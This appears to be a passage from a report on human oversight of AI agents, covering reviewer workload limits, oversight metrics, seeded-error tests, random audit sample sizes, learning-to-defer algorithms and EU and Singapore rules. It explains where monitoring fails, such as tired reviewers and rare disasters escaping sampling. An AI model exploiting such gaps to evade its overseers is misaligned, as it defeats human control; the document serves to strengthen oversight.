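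Whoever sets the limit must rely on judgement, because Reid and colleagues don't suggest a number or cite any organisation that has tested the scheme. Users whose agents are paused will press for a higher limit or a broader allow-rule, and an agent's owner has an incentive to call its work high priority, so somebody other than those users should set the limit. Agents that create helper agents also need a ceiling on the number of helpers, as the report separately recommends, or a few large jobs could use up everyone's share.

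Reid and colleagues list six things to track. Each can mislead if a manager looks at it alone.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the queue | How long open requests have waited | Improves when old requests expire |
| Approvals per hour | How fast reviewers work | Rises when they stop reading |
| Dwell time | How long a reviewer spends on a request | Counts time when the request is open but nobody is reading it |
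| Escalation rate | How often requests go to someone else | Can fall because reviewers are too rushed to ask |
| Override rate | How often reviewers go against the agent | Falls if agents improve or if reviewers stop reading |
| Share of seeded errors caught | Whether reviewers notice known bad requests | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The last measure is the most useful because it is the only direct test. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying old requests as well as inventing bad ones. Someone with plenty of time works out the right answer, and the company compares it with what reviewers decide under a normal load to see how much the pressure worsens their decisions.

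A company could use the same method to set its limit. To tell reliably whether reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors at one workload but only 60% at a higher one, it would need about 80 seeded errors at each. If one request in 100 were seeded, a team that answers 1,200 a day would finish the test in about 14 working days. The seeded requests would take up 1% of the reviewers' time and might make them more alert, since they would see harmful requests more often.

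Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool or roll back its work. They also recommend reserving some decisions for people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need. This leaves reviewers less time in the short run, because those decisions take longer than approvals.

### Checking a sample afterwards

A company can let low-risk actions run and have someone inspect a random sample later. If a share $f$ of the actions are failures, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-f)^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one when $f$ is 1%, the company needs

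$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means a sample of 299 actions, whether the agents took 10,000 actions that month or ten million. If the sample contains no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If it contains one, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who recognises 80% of them needs to check 373 actions. An auditor as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who recognised 13.6%, needs to check about 2,200. Auditors should therefore spend longer on each action than an ordinary approval takes, and should be able to see the agent's log and the action's result.

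No agent is waiting on an audit, so reviewers can put one aside when an approval request arrives. The three reviewers in the earlier example have about 30 spare minutes an hour between them, which they need to absorb surges. They can fill those minutes with audits without making the queue noticeably longer. At five minutes each, 299 audits would take them a little over six days.

Sampling is unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one Python script in 50,000 does serious damage, the company would have to audit about 150,000 scripts for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. An audit also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. Sampling works best for frequent, minor mistakes, and for checking whether an allow-rule or an automated reviewer works as well as the company believes.

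Auditors need a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate, though they will find more failures per hour if they pick whatever looks suspicious. A company can do both, provided that it keeps the two sets of results separate.

### Algorithms that decide who reviews what

Researchers who study "learning to defer" look at how software should divide cases between a model and people. The simplest methods send a person every case the model is unsure about, regardless of whether the person is likely to do better or has time. Two newer methods account for people's limits, and Turan draws on both in the simulation of a tiring reviewer.

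*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF, which trains two models on past cases. One estimates the right answer, and the other estimates how likely each person is to get a given case right. Each past case includes its details, the right answer, the cost of a mistake, and one person's decision. Mistakes that cost more count for more in the training.

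DeCCaF then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. Let $P_{ij}$ be the estimated chance that decision-maker $j$, who may be a person or the model, is right about case $i$. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ gets that case and 0 otherwise, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases that $j$ can take. The software looks for the assignment that achieves

$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_j P_{ij}A_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i A_{ij}\le H_j$$

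Assigning the batch together matters because the best reviewer for one request may be needed more on another. Suppose a database specialist has a 90% chance of being right about a table deletion and 95% about an email, and a generalist has 60% and 85%. Each has time for one request. If the email arrives first and goes to the specialist, the generalist gets the deletion, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving the specialist the deletion and the generalist the email raises it to 1.75.

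Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the flagged applications between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. They ran six scenarios with different costs and numbers of flagged applications. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the main competing method in five of the six scenarios.

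In the sixth scenario, DeCCaF did no better than assigning cases at random. There, a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, and the software couldn't predict which analysts would be right. This result is discouraging for approval requests, where a missed danger can do thousands of times as much harm as a needless refusal. DeCCaF also needs the right answers to past cases, which nobody establishes for most approvals, though audits and seeded errors could supply some. And it works in batches, while an agent that needs an answer now can't wait for the day's other requests.

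DeCCaF assumes that each analyst's accuracy stays the same all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption in a method called FALCON. The software decides whether to send each case to a person based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. Each case sent to the person affects their accuracy on later ones. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible over the session, while keeping the person's share of the work between two set limits.

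The tests used simulated people. One started at 90% accuracy, rose to 100% after the first 5% of the session, and later declined towards 70%. Zhang and colleagues used four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between person and model. FALCON beat the best competing method by between 0.9 and 3 percentage points. On the everyday objects, when every method had trained on the same kind of person, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points if the person hardly tired and 5 points if they tired fast.

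FALCON still did best in a further test that based the simulated person's decline on real measurements of radiologists, who at first recalled 78% of the cases that needed it and 66% after 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no real person took part and that the simulation treats every case as equally tiring. It also leaves out short breaks. The simulated people started out far more accurate than Anthropic's testers, so there was more attention for the software to preserve.

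Neither method is ready to run an approval queue, but a company can use the ideas without the software. It can route database requests to people who know the database, send difficult requests to whoever has answered the fewest that day, and stop sending requests to anyone who has reached a limit. Alves and colleagues point out that under the first two rules, the best reviewers get the hardest cases, so their records may look worse than those of weaker colleagues. They suggest giving everyone some random cases to allow a fair comparison.

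Both methods also assume that a person who gets a case will answer it. FALCON does not distinguish a reviewer who has left for the day from one who is rested, because neither has answered anything recently. DeCCaF can set an absent person's capacity to zero, but only if someone records that the person is away.

### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing credit, so an agent that tidies databases or writes ordinary code is not normally covered. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. The article also requires a way to stop the system safely.

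Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply.

Article 14 sets no maximum workload for an overseer and no general rule for unanswered requests. It doesn't require approval of every action, so a company could comply by having someone monitor the system and step in when needed. But if nobody is watching overnight, nobody can step in, and it would be hard to call the system effectively overseen. The closest the article comes to a rule about silence is its provision on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at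 least two people have separately confirmed it, so a failure to respond has the same effect as a refusal.

Singapore launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The ministry's industry agency, IMDA, recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the oversight still works. In a May update, IMDA added human approvals to its list of an agent's safety components, according to a law firm's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

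The Singapore guidance addresses the problem of overloaded reviewers more directly than Article 14 does. According to Blockport's news report *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, it accepts that people can't continuously review every workflow at scale and warns of alert fatigue. It reportedly also suggests how often people override the agent as one indicator for audits, though this is a weak indicator by itself.

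The Gradient Institute proposal covers reviewer workload most fully, but it is advice and does not commit the Australian government. Its controls for overloaded reviewers include no rule for requests that expire, and none of its six measures counts them. But its remedy of adding delay implies that an action should wait while reviewers catch up. IMDA's recommendation has a similar implication, since an action that runs because no one responded has not had human approval. A company that follows either one should therefore deny unanswered requests by default at its high-stakes checkpoints, and decide separately about the few actions, such as an emergency stop, where waiting is more dangerous than acting without approval.
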